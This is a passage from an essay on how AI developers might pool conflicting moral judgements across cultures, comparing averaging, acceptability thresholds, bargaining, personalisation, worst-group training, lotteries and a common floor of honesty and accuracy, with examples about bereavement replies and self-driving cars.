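The middle option has the highest average only if m is above 6. Whether the groups accept it depends on their acceptability thresholds, which are not in the table. A group's threshold is the lowest value at which it will still accept an option.

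If m is 5 and both groups have a threshold of 5, everyone accepts the middle option. But A's favourite has the higher average, 6 to 5, so B gets an option it values at 0. If m is 6.5, averaging selects the middle option, which everyone accepts if the threshold is 5 and nobody accepts if it is 7. Averaging can therefore select an acceptable compromise, but not reliably.

If A made up 90 per cent of the population, the middle option's value, m, would have to be above 9 for it to win, even though both groups would be as willing to accept it as before. Preference comparisons help even less because they do not record m. If people choose reliably, standard training gives A's favourite the highest score whatever m is.

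Members of a real group have different thresholds for accepting an option, so someone has to decide how many must accept it before the group counts as accepting it. A bare majority may be too few if the rest find the option intolerable. Researchers also have to ask people what they could accept, because they can't infer thresholds from ordinary ratings. One person may rate a reply 4 out of 10 and tolerate it, while another rates it 6 and refuses it on principle.

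### Consensus, bargains and overlapping consensus

A compromise differs from a consensus, though people often use the words interchangeably. In a consensus, everyone thinks the option is right. For example, if two cultures both believe that a doctor should never mock a patient, neither gives up anything by accepting a rule against it. In a compromise, the disagreement remains, and at least one side gets less than it wanted.

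A bargain is closer to a compromise. In the theory that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, each side has a fallback, meaning what it gets if there is no agreement. Nash proved that, under a few conditions of rationality and symmetry, the solution is the option that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks:

(value to A − A's fallback) × (value to B − B's fallback).

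Suppose A and B are dividing ten units of something. If both have a fallback of 2, the product of their gains over their fallbacks is highest when each gets 5. If A's fallback is 6 and B's is 0, the product is highest when A gets 8 and B gets 2.

This method has an advantage over averaging when cultures use rating scales differently. If A doubled all its numbers, every product would double and the same option would win, whereas an average would shift towards A. But people with moral convictions, unlike bargainers, may reject an option that is better than the fallback, so an acceptability threshold can be higher than the fallback. For example, a pacifist may turn down a well-paid job in an arms factory even if the alternative is unemployment.

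The philosopher John Rawls set a more demanding standard in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In what he called an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. A believer may support religious toleration because forced faith is worthless, and a secular liberal may support it because people should run their own lives. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. An overlapping consensus should survive a shift in power because nobody regards the principle as a concession.

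Rawls's citizens have different reasons for supporting toleration, but their agreement is real because they support toleration itself. The agreement on Mongin's bridge was spurious because his voters supported the bridge for effects they disagreed about. Rawls's citizens could still disagree about what toleration requires in a new case. Rawls also intended overlapping consensus for a society's basic political framework, and it would be too much to expect it on every question people might ask a chatbot. For most of those questions, a compromise is more realistic.

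### When there is nothing in the middle

The table applies only when a middle option exists, and many moral cases have none. A car with failed brakes, for example, has to hit one group or the other. In other cases a middle option exists but has little value for anyone. A doctor could tell a cancer patient that the illness is "serious" and leave out the rest. People who put the patient first may consider this evasive, and people who put the family first may think it frightens the patient for no purpose, so both might value it at 2 out of 10.

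A middle position also fails when people object to an act itself, not to how much of it is done. A vegetarian who objects to eating meat, for example, would not accept a smaller portion of it. If one culture regards a practice as an insult to the dead and another regards it as a duty, performing half of it may offend the first without fulfilling the duty felt by the second.

A new option sometimes works where a halfway point doesn't. The doctor can ask patients how much they want to know, as the researchers in the Los Angeles survey recommended. The two cultures then only have to agree on who should decide what patients hear. A patient who wants every detail can have it, and one who would rather leave matters to a son or daughter can do that. Each culture gives up having its own rule apply to everybody.

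Families who fear that the question would reveal the news might accept it if the doctor asked when ordering the tests, before there is any news. Asking early would not satisfy families who think a sick parent should not have to make such decisions at all. So the new option is a good candidate for a compromise, but somebody has to find out whether people accept it.

Letting people choose for themselves has limits. Pedestrians can't tell a self-driving car what they would choose before it has to act. And if people in one culture believe that a practice harms children, they won't see letting each family decide as a compromise, because the children they worry about belong to the families that will continue the practice.

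### Asking people what they could accept

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 Malaysians judged chatbot replies to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt, with three replies written by different AI models. They marked each reply as acceptable or unacceptable in the Malaysian context and could accept all of them or none, a kind of answer that preference comparisons leave out.

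On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 per cent), at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority, meaning at least two of the three participants. On these prompts, a developer who kept only the most widely accepted reply would have discarded at least one other with majority support. For example, on a prompt about solidarity with Gaza in the workplace, all three participants accepted a reply with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against the risk to a career.

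Chua and colleagues illustrate the idea with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either date can be reasonable, depending on what the person asking means by Malaysia. Training on a single winner would teach a model one date and treat the other as inferior. Averaging the dates gives 1960, when neither event happened. A reply that gave both dates and explained the difference would probably satisfy nearly everyone.

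The 79 per cent is close to what chance would produce, given how often participants accepted replies. They marked replies as acceptable in 625 of 963 ratings, or 65 per cent. If every rating had independently had a 65 per cent chance of acceptance, whatever the reply said, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. When all three participants had to accept a reply, 21.5 per cent of prompts had several such replies, compared with about 18 per cent expected by chance. The study is good evidence that people accept more than one reply when they are free to do so, but not that they converged on particular replies.

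The researchers also didn't test for compromise between cultures. They assigned participants to prompts at random, so the two people who accepted a reply could easily have come from the same ethnic group. Nine of the 20 participants were Chinese, five were Malay, two were Indian, and four came from indigenous peoples of Sabah and Sarawak. Chua and colleagues say such a sample can't show how common the pattern is in Malaysia.

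The question format is still better than a forced choice between two replies. With acceptance ratings from enough people in each group, a developer could look for replies that every group accepts.

### OpenAI's survey of the public

AI companies have begun to consult the public on a larger scale, although mostly about what people prefer. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four replies to each of five to 20 prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI then had a version of GPT-5 rank the same replies according to its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, and compared the two sets of rankings.

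People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This is decent evidence that the document is not far from what the participants wanted on average, though the result might have differed if another model had interpreted it. It is weak evidence of whether they could accept the document, because someone can rank four replies in exactly the order it implies and still find the best one unacceptable. One culture could also have agreed much less often than the others, even with an overall figure of 80 per cent.

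OpenAI identified changes that would bring the document closer to the participants' views and reviewed them internally, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected others. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the survey, one adopted change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience whatever politician or party it concerns. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political content more closely to its audience, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a huge scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred until it had better safeguards.

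There is a good argument against simply doing what participants wanted. They judged one conversation at a time, and someone who accepts one tailored political message may object to a system that sends a different one to every voter. OpenAI points out that its study was not designed to reveal such effects. But a company that cites these effects also decides how much they matter. The final proposals were OpenAI's judgement, informed by public preferences, and participants had no opportunity to accept or refuse them.

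The same participants also gave reasons for their rankings. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report that participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria, many of them conflicting, for 986 prompts. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary, and another was to include the Islamic context.

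A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four criteria per prompt that have high average ratings and are compatible with one another. These criteria are not necessarily acceptable compromises, because they can still be unacceptable to some of the people they affect. In one prompt, a parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short list for that prompt includes encouraging the parent to express unconditional love, which people with very different beliefs could accept. It also includes affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which a parent with traditional religious beliefs would probably reject.

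Selecting criteria by their average rating makes this likely. If 70 per cent of people rate a criterion at +10 and 30 per cent rate it at −10, its mean is +4, which beats a criterion that everyone rates at +3. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also write that when preferences are split, any single score "necessarily encodes a particular compromise". Here "compromise" means a way of weighting people's views that somebody chose for them.

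In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the reply that better met the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs, so they predicted the pooled judgement better than individual ones. The full dataset would be a better place to look for compromises, because a researcher could search it for criteria that hardly anybody rated below zero. But participants did not see the criteria that others had added, so only the person who wrote each of those rated it.

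### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, consults people in more countries than OpenAI did and lets them respond to one another. Its *Global Dialogues* explains that it recruits participants through the research platform Prolific for sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a website for group discussions. People answer open questions in writing and rate other people's answers. Nobody could rate thousands of answers, so the software estimates most of the agreement from a small number of ratings, according to *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), which describes an earlier use of the method.

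The process also uses bridging, which favours answers with support from groups that usually disagree. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 90 per cent of one and 50 per cent of the other support answer A, while 65 per cent of each support answer B. Answer A has the higher average support, 70 per cent against 65, but a bridging rule that ranks answers by their support in the less supportive group would choose answer B. This is closer to a search for compromises, although agreeing with a statement is not the same as accepting a policy.

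*Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, reports that people across cultures wanted AI systems to be transparent, to explain their decisions and to give people some recourse when things go wrong. They also broadly supported guardrails on automated decisions and on AI agents that act for individuals. Agnew, the organisation's research director, says one of the sharpest cultural divides was over whether AI could be conscious. People in Arabic-speaking regions categorically rejected the idea, while those in southern Europe were open to it.

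People agree more easily on general principles. Those who all want "recourse" may still disagree about whether someone should be able to appeal a chatbot's refusal to discuss religion. In the United States, the Collective Intelligence Project brought together about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives and found over 70 per cent agreement across political groups on what counts as political bias in AI. This is encouraging because the subject is contested, but people who share a definition of bias can still disagree about whether a particular reply is biased.

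The eighth Global Dialogue, which covered 1,041 people in 64 countries, gives a reason not to treat a shared preference as a settlement. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 52 per cent preferred a future with guaranteed jobs and 39 per cent one with a guaranteed income. Jobs led clearly in most regions, with a near-even split in North America. Participants disagreed much more about the reasons. Only 10 per cent of Buddhist participants agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and corruption, compared with 75 per cent of participants in Indonesia. A jobs programme that forced idle people to work might therefore please the participants in Indonesia and appal the Buddhist ones. These subgroup figures are rough, since the sample averages only 16 people per country.

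Support can also depend on who carries out a policy. When the organisers asked what people would want for their communities if AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent chose free public services and 10 per cent chose cash. When they asked how a global fund should deliver its resources, 67 per cent chose direct cash payments to people and 9 per cent chose government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want the services but do not trust governments to provide them, which fits the 56 per cent who said they distrusted their government. The questions differed, so other explanations are possible. Still, anyone testing a compromise should tell participants who would carry it out.

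In the eighth round of Global Dialogues, which the organisation calls the world's most representative system of its kind, 67 per cent of participants were under 35 and all had reliable internet access. Hadfield (2026) compared participants in seven rounds with the world's population on an index where 1 is a perfect match. Scores for fine-grained demographic groups were only 0.33 to 0.36, about 43 per cent of the highest score possible with samples of that size. The organisation's accounts of participation in 2025 also differ. *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds and over 10,000 people, while the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports seven rounds and over 6,000.

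As with OpenAI's survey, participants do not decide how the results are used. The Collective Intelligence Project invites companies and public bodies to become "committed audiences", which promise to take the results into account. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did so in earlier consultations. Meta, Cohere and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs were among those that used the 2025 results. These users were free to ignore any of the results, and the organisation's review of the year names them but does not list any results they rejected.

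### Rotten compromises

An option might be wrong to adopt even if every group in the negotiation accepted it. The philosopher Avishai Margalit, in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation. One of his examples is the settlement over slavery in the United States Constitution. Delegates from northern and southern states accepted it in 1787, but enslaved people had no delegates. The settlement protected the slave trade for twenty years and required free states to return people who had escaped.

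A defender of compromise can reply that the settlement failed the acceptance test because the people it affected most were not asked. This reply is strong, and it gives the acceptance test an advantage over averaging. Suppose groups A and B both value an option at 5, their threshold for accepting it, and a third group, 5 per cent of the population, values it at 0. Including the third group lowers the average only from 5 to 4.75. Under the acceptance test, the third group's refusal is enough to rule the option out as a compromise.

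But somebody has to notice that the third group exists. An organisation that consults people on whether Indian culture requires widows to avoid fish may hear from everyone except widows. Some of those affected, such as small children, can't say what they accept. Each additional group also makes it more likely that every option will be unacceptable to at least one group. For example, a group that dislikes seeing its neighbours dance could block a rule that allows dancing.

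Margalit's standard could limit such vetoes, because cruelty and humiliation are much worse than having to tolerate something distasteful. It also applies whatever the parties think, so two cultures can't make a cruel practice acceptable by agreeing to it. A universalist will find this easy to defend. A relativist who bases morality on each group's own standards will ask whose idea of humiliation counts, and people from honour and dignity cultures would disagree about a public insult. They would be less likely to disagree about slavery, which is the kind of case Margalit meant his prohibition to cover.

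He still argued that people should often give up some justice for peace, and that ordinary compromises have to be judged case by case. His objection shows that the parties' acceptance of a compromise is not enough to justify it. That objection gives little reason to reject a settlement over how doctors should break bad news, unless the settlement allows them to treat some patients cruelly.

### Accepting because there is no alternative

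People may also accept an option because their alternative is worse. In the Nash bargain, B accepted 2 units out of 10 because it would have got nothing without an agreement, while A could have got 6. Both gained by accepting. Speakers of a small language may likewise accept a chatbot with foreign moral assumptions because no company offers them another. A survey that recorded only their acceptance would make the chatbot look like a fair compromise.

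Prolonged weakness can also change what people think they are entitled to. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that people who live with deprivation often adjust their desires to what seems possible. They may then sincerely report a low threshold, so asking them to be honest would not reveal the problem.

Whether a weak group accepts a compromise still matters, even though its acceptance does not make the terms fair. A group that can refuse an option is better off than one whose ratings are only averaged with everyone else's, and outsiders who dismiss a weak group's acceptance as false may be imposing their own values.

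A better reply is to improve the fallback before asking. If A and B both had a fallback of 2, the Nash solution would give each of them 5. Researchers can't usually change people's circumstances, but they can ask whether people would still accept an option if they could refuse it without losing anything. They can also ask why people accept it, since a yes-or-no survey counts both "It respects what matters to us" and "we have no choice" as acceptance. Only acceptance for the first reason is likely to last if the group becomes stronger.

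If every group must accept the result, a group that is content with the present situation can refuse every change, and a group that overstates its threshold can extract concessions from groups that answer honestly. In the first example, where both groups' real threshold was 5, A could claim that it would accept nothing below 7. The middle option would then appear to fail, and if the decision fell back on a majority vote, A would get its favourite. An organisation seeking a compromise therefore has to decide in advance what happens if it finds none, and that default should not be the first choice of the group that can most easily hold out.

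In the cancer case, a hospital could propose asking each patient how much they want to know, and test whether families accept this by also offering them a doctor who follows their own custom. If most families in each culture still chose the doctor who asks, the hospital would have good evidence that they were not merely putting up with the policy.

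## Alternatives to one pooled standard

Several proposals would let AI systems follow one procedure but give different people different answers, as a doctor does when asking patients how much they want to know. Others keep a single answer but change how developers choose it. Two cases help to test these proposals. In the first, a bereaved person may want a chatbot's reply to mention faith or to leave it out, and the chatbot can reply differently to the next person. In the second, a regulator has to decide whether a driverless car with failed brakes may take people's ages into account, and the rule will bind passengers, pedestrians and other drivers whether or not they agree with it.

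### Different replies for different people

Suppose half of a chatbot's users want a religious reply and half want a secular one, and each user values the preferred reply at 1 and the other at 0. If the chatbot gives every user the religious reply with probability p, religious users get an average of p and secular users get 1 − p, so the overall mean is 1/2 for any p. A chatbot that could identify each user's group could give everyone their preferred reply, for a mean of 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, by Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, uses an example of this form to show that a group-aware policy can do better than any single policy applied to everyone.

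Letting each owner choose a car's setting doesn't work on the road. If half the population wants cars to favour children and half wants them to ignore age, half of the cars around any pedestrian would follow the rule that pedestrian rejects, and pedestrians can't choose whose brakes fail. If people care about the rule that governs the cars near them, the mean is 1/2 again.

Chatbot users belong to several groups at once. A young Brazilian Catholic belongs to at least three, and ten groups can overlap in up to 1,024 ways, which leaves few annotators for each combination. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this by learning one mixture of replies per group and giving each user a weighted blend of the mixtures for their groups. Each comparison updates every group the annotator belongs to, and a group gains weight when its own mixture would have done better than the blend. Nash learning, which looks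 for replies that no alternative beats on average, gives a worst-case guarantee only to the population as a whole. With enough comparisons, the blended method gives that guarantee to every group. However, for the same accuracy, a group that makes up 1 per cent of users requires about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10 per cent.

The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The method used one simulated comparison per person and data on which of six overlapping groups, such as people who work from home, each person belonged to. The researchers measured distortion within each group by dividing the satisfaction its best single mixture would give by the satisfaction the method gave. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population. That group therefore got about 93 per cent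 of the satisfaction its best mixture would have given, compared with about 78 per cent under Nash learning.

Serving the coffees at random, with no training, scored 1.12. Most of the improvement over Nash learning therefore came from undoing damage that pooling had done to some groups. In a second test, which used six answers to a science question, random selection did much worse (1.74), partly because two of the answers were wrong. Neither test involved moral disagreement or different cultures.

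The gain also depends on how well a group label predicts preferences. Suppose 65 per cent of people in one country want the religious reply and 65 per cent in another, equally large country want the secular one. Giving each country its majority's reply yields a mean of 0.65, which is better than the 0.5 from a single reply for both but far from 1. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the population-wide guarantee if the labels carry no information about preferences.

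### Minorities within a culture, and guessing who the user is

Tailoring by country can repeat the original problem within each country. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to follow the norms of nine countries. It selected 62 World Values Survey questions on which the dominant answers differ between countries, and wrote each country's dominant answer as a statement of its norm. During training, another model scored a reply +1 if it supported a relevant norm and −1 if it contradicted any.

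This worked by the researchers' own measure, on which 100 is a perfect match between the model's survey answers and a country's. The average over the nine countries rose from 72 to 83. But if 55 per cent of a country agrees with a statement, the reward penalises any reply that expresses the view of the other 45 per cent. Most moral variation is within countries, so a model's answers can move closer to every country's and still go against the views of many people in each.

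Asking a model to imitate a culture does not reliably capture the views of that culture's minorities either. Yao and colleagues found that models simulating four Asian cultures understated the diversity of people's values and reflected some subgroups more than others.

A developer also has to find out which culture a user belongs to. Yao and colleagues considered nationality, ethnicity, residence, length of residence, language, family background and self-reported identity together when they recruited participants, because no single attribute was enough. A chatbot often has only the user's language and rough location. An Arabic speaker in Cairo may be a Muslim, a Copt or an atheist, and a wrong guess could hurt a user who has just had a death in the family.

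In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) suggest filling in missing context from location, language or earlier conversation, but they consider it best to ask a clarifying question. The chatbot could ask whether the user finds comfort in faith. It would then not need to guess the user's culture, though some people will find the question intrusive.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, goes further, arguing that models should adapt to individuals. A user from a mostly religious culture would then not have to receive a religious reply. Gârbacea describes personalisation as helping minorities without disadvantaging the majority, and cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. Those gains are encouraging for adapting to a user's style and interests, but they provide little evidence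 about moral advice.

Yao and colleagues point out that what is appropriate in a social situation depends on relationships and shared expectations as well as a person's own preferences. This is a good reason to consider cultures and not only individuals. For example, someone who asks a chatbot what to say to a widow at a funeral needs to know what she and her family expect. A chatbot that had learned only the user's preferences would give poor advice.

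### People outside the conversation

Gârbacea would limit personalisation according to whom it affects. Tone, format and level of detail mainly affect the user, so a model may adapt them freely. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the treatment of content that harms third parties must be the same for everyone. Value-laden topics and emotionally charged situations fall between these two categories, and Gârbacea allows personalisation there with safeguards such as transparency and user control. The condolence probably belongs in this middle category, and the rule for cars clearly must be universal.

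The principle is sound, but it leaves little moral disagreement for personalisation to resolve. For example, a parent may ask a chatbot whether to hit a child who has stolen something. According to UNICEF figures that Kazeev and Phan cite, about 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe that physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Agreeing with a parent who holds this belief would satisfy the parent, but the child would bear the effects. Advice about a mother's diagnosis or a daughter's marriage also affects someone other than the user. Cultures also disagree about what harms other people, so applying the principle requires the kind of judgement that personalisation was meant to avoid.

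Another worry is that groups would lose touch with one another. If religious and secular users only ever saw their own kind of condolence, each might find the other's strange or even offensive. Gârbacea takes this danger seriously, but replies that pooled models have an opposite fault. One study the paper cites found that prolonged use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70 per cent. The paper proposes requiring personalised models to show people a range of views. That would be intrusive in a condolence but sensible when a secular user wants to write to a devout neighbour, so the model can adapt its default reply and keep the other kind available.

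Personalisation also requires a record of the user. Gârbacea notes that systems can infer political views, health conditions and sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences. Such inferences could be dangerous in countries that criminalise consensual same-sex activity. Kazeev and Phan cite a count of 67 such countries. Gârbacea would minimise data collection and let users see, correct and delete their profiles. A chatbot that asks about faith only when it matters, and doesn't store the answer, avoids most of this risk.

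### Training for the worst-served group

When everyone has to get the same answer, developers can compare the possible answers by how well each serves the group it serves worst, and choose the one that does best on that measure. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this without knowing the annotators' backgrounds. They start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices. They then retrain each model on its own annotators and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. Finally, they train the language model, at each step raising its score with whichever group currently scores it lowest.

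In their experiments, a single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70 per cent of the time when the other group was the same size, 49 per cent when the other group was twice as large, and 42 per cent when it was ten times as large, which is worse than guessing. In one test at the ten-to-one ratio, the language model trained on the single reward beat the original model in 55 per cent of comparisons by the majority's standards but only 45 per cent by the minority's. The model trained for the worst-served group won about 58 per cent by the majority's standards and 60 per cent by the minority's.

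GPT-4 simulated the annotators, and the evaluation used only 50 prompts. In a smaller demonstration, the majority wanted film reviews to be positive and the minority wanted them to be short. A review can be both, so this is weak evidence about groups whose wishes conflict.

The next table gives invented values for a bereavement chatbot that has to send everyone the same reply.

| | Secular users (80%) | Religious users (20%) | Mean | Lowest |
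|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular reply | 1 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| Religious reply | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Reply that asks about faith | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

Averaging selects the secular reply, while protecting the worst-served group selects the question. But protecting the worst-served group could let a very small group decide the rule for the cars. Suppose 99 per cent of people value a rule that ignores age at 0.9 and the other 1 per cent value it at 0.3, while everyone values an alternative at 0.4. Protecting the worst-served group selects the alternative, which lowers the mean from 0.89 to 0.4.

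It is also hard to tell which group is worst served, because comparisons fix only the differences between a group's scores. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores would make it look well served without changing any prediction. A better measure is how far each group falls short of the best it could have had. Brodkey and colleagues use each group's own best policy as the benchmark because a method that only limits the largest loss can leave other groups far from what was possible for them. If there are only two possible rules in the car example, ignoring age leaves the 1 per cent only 0.1 short of their best, while the alternative leaves everyone else 0.5 short, so cars would ignore age. But a very small group could still decide the rule if it had more to lose than anyone else. To limit that, a developer might set a minimum for every group and maximise the average subject to that minimum.

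The method also protects only the groups it identifies. If a developer sets the number of groups to two, it will assign members of a small third culture to whichever group they resemble more, where the other members can outvote them.

### Drawing lots

Another way to share out a single decision is to leave it partly to chance. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, which Nash learning approximates. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other mixture would get more votes, on average, in a head-to-head comparison. Adding near-copies of a reply, such as paraphrases, doesn't change the other replies' chances.

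A maximal lottery chooses at random only when no option beats all the others. If 51 per cent of people want cars to ignore age and 49 per cent want them to favour children, cars always ignore age. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that a tiny change in the population can then reverse the outcome, and that standard training has the same fault. They want each option's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best.

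The most direct way to achieve this is to pick a person at random and do what that person wants, which voting theorists call random dictatorship. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's answer matters only if the draw picks them. But populations with different favourites can produce identical comparisons, so comparison data are not enough to reproduce random dictatorship.

Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on the share of people who favour each option most. People whose favourite is option a will choose it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed a's lowest share of the vote against any rival. The method gives each option a probability proportional to this limit.

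Suppose 60 per cent of users rank a secular reply first, a general one second and a religious one last, and the other 40 per cent rank them in the opposite order. Against each rival, the secular reply gets 60 per cent of the vote and the religious reply gets 40 per cent. The general reply gets 40 per cent against the secular one and 60 per cent against the religious one. The limits are therefore 0.6 for the secular reply and 0.4 for each of the others. They add up to 1.4, so the chatbot gives the secular reply 43 per cent of the time (0.6/1.4) and each of the others 29 per cent (0.4/1.4). Each group's favourite gets about 71 per cent of its fair share (1/1.4).

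The general reply can be selected even though it is nobody's favourite, which can be an advantage. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) criticises random dictatorship because it can never select a compromise that almost satisfies everybody. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that the resulting loss, measured as distortion, has no upper limit. Suppose each of 1,000 people values a different favourite at 1 and everyone else's favourite at 0, and all of them value a common second choice at 0.99. A random dictator then delivers an average value of 0.001, while the second choice would deliver 0.99.

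Representing groups proportionally sometimes means choosing less popular options. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee every group a share and always select an option that beats all the others. They tested their proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The films it recommended beat a randomly chosen film 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for standard training. But it gave every film at least 49 per cent of its fair share on average, while standard training gave the least favoured films nothing. The results for language models were weaker. On questions about favourite colours, the proportional method gave the worst-represented group only 9 per cent of its fair share.

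A chatbot that can tell its users apart does not need such a lottery. If users split 60 to 40 between two replies and the chatbot picks each reply at random in those proportions, the chance that a randomly chosen user gets the reply they prefer is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The reply that religious users prefer is given 40 per cent of the time, but most religious users still get the other one. Always giving the majority's reply would satisfy 60 per cent of users, and asking each user which reply they prefer could satisfy nearly everyone.

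For the cars, a lottery might seem fair. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that when more people have a claim to a good than can receive it, a lottery respects every claim by giving each person a chance. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), some participants who had to decide which patient should get a kidney chose to flip a coin. They may have thought this was fair, but the paper's models suggest that many people do it to avoid a difficult decision.

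Broome's argument supports drawing lots between people who need a kidney. It gives much less support to drawing lots between moral rules, because supporters of a rule do not have a claim to see it applied to others. If 10 per cent of a population thinks cars should avoid high-status pedestrians first, it doesn't follow that cars should do so in one accident in ten. Anyone who pools judgements to find the truth should also reject the lottery. If one of two answers is 60 per cent likely to be right and the other 40 per cent, always choosing the likelier one gives a 60 per cent chance of being right, while choosing between them in those proportions gives 52 per cent. The remaining argument for a lottery is that everyone deserves an equal say, which is a reason to give each person the same chance of deciding but does not make every possible decision acceptable.

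Drawing a new rule for each accident makes the problem worse. If a rule that nearly everyone finds appalling has a 1 per cent chance of being drawn each time, the chance that a car follows it at least once in 500 accidents is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99 per cent. Drawing one rule for all cars avoids this, but that rule then binds everyone, as it would after a vote. A more promising option is to make chance part of the rule itself. A car that must hit one of two people could choose between them at random, which treats their claims to live as equal. Cultures that agree on equal treatment could accept this even if they agreed on nothing else.

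### Keeping the disagreement in view

Developers can also postpone the choice by training a model to record how far people disagree. The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each response a spread of scores instead of one. In one version, response a has a mean score μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), and the probability that an annotator prefers a to b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

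where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ marks a response that some people like much more than others do. More data will not shrink it, because it measures disagreement and not the model's ignorance.

The researchers also calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses. With this version of the method, the share was 89 per cent for their helpfulness data and 77 per cent for their harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. A developer who saw such a drop would know that the annotators were answering different questions or applying different standards to the same question.

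A single pair of responses can't show how widely people's scores are spread. If 72 per cent of people prefer response a, the mean scores could be 0.58 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 5.8 apart with a combined spread of 10. The method has to infer the spread from patterns across many comparisons, which do not always reveal it. Brodkey and colleagues describe training a set of reward models so that, for every pair, the share of models preferring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. This preserves the size of each disagreement, but it also starts from comparisons. Keeping the annotators' identities or asking for ratings would provide more information.

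A chatbot that knows people disagree still has to decide what to say. A grieving user doesn't want a breakdown of opinion about condolences, but if scores vary widely, the chatbot could ask about the user's faith before mentioning heaven. When a son asks whether it is wrong to hide a diagnosis from his mother, an honest account of how families and doctors disagree could help him more than a verdict.

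Reporting views also risks making a cruel or mistaken one look respectable. Separating reporting from imitation partly addresses this. Kazeev and Phan object to models that reproduce the exact frequency of misogyny in a population. If 30 per cent of people held misogynistic views, a chatbot that expressed contempt for women in 30 per cent of its replies would reproduce that frequency. It could instead tell a researcher how common the views are and correct any factual errors in them.

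A self-driving car has to act even when people disagree about what it should do, but a record of the disagreement is still useful to the regulator. It would show that people disagree much more about age than about sparing humans before animals, so the regulator could focus consultation on the disputed part of the rule.

### A common floor

The last proposal is to set some requirements for everyone and allow variation beyond them. Kazeev and Phan argue that AI should aim at competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem well, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. These limits can't be traded for usefulness. A model must not lie even if the lie would do the user good, and it should refuse if it can't help without breaking a limit.

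Above this floor, a model may adapt its language, manner and assumptions to local custom. It may also adapt its advice on trade-offs where no external test shows that one side is right, such as the one between family duty and independence. It should not adapt to values that fall below the floor, such as a local tolerance of bribery.

The proposal works well in the bereavement case. The chatbot may mention faith to a religious user, but it would be dishonest for it to say that the user's mother is in heaven if it does not represent that as true. It can instead explain what the user's religion teaches or help to find a prayer. Few believers would object to this, and a secular user can get a different reply.

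Kazeev and Phan offer an argument more than a test of a system. Part of their evidence that majorities reject the floor is weak. They cite a survey in which 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but people can believe this and still hate it. Their evidence on sycophancy is better. Annotators tend to reward agreement more than correction, so a model that learns only from approval will tell people what they want to hear. An accuracy requirement that does not depend on approval is a sensible protection against this.

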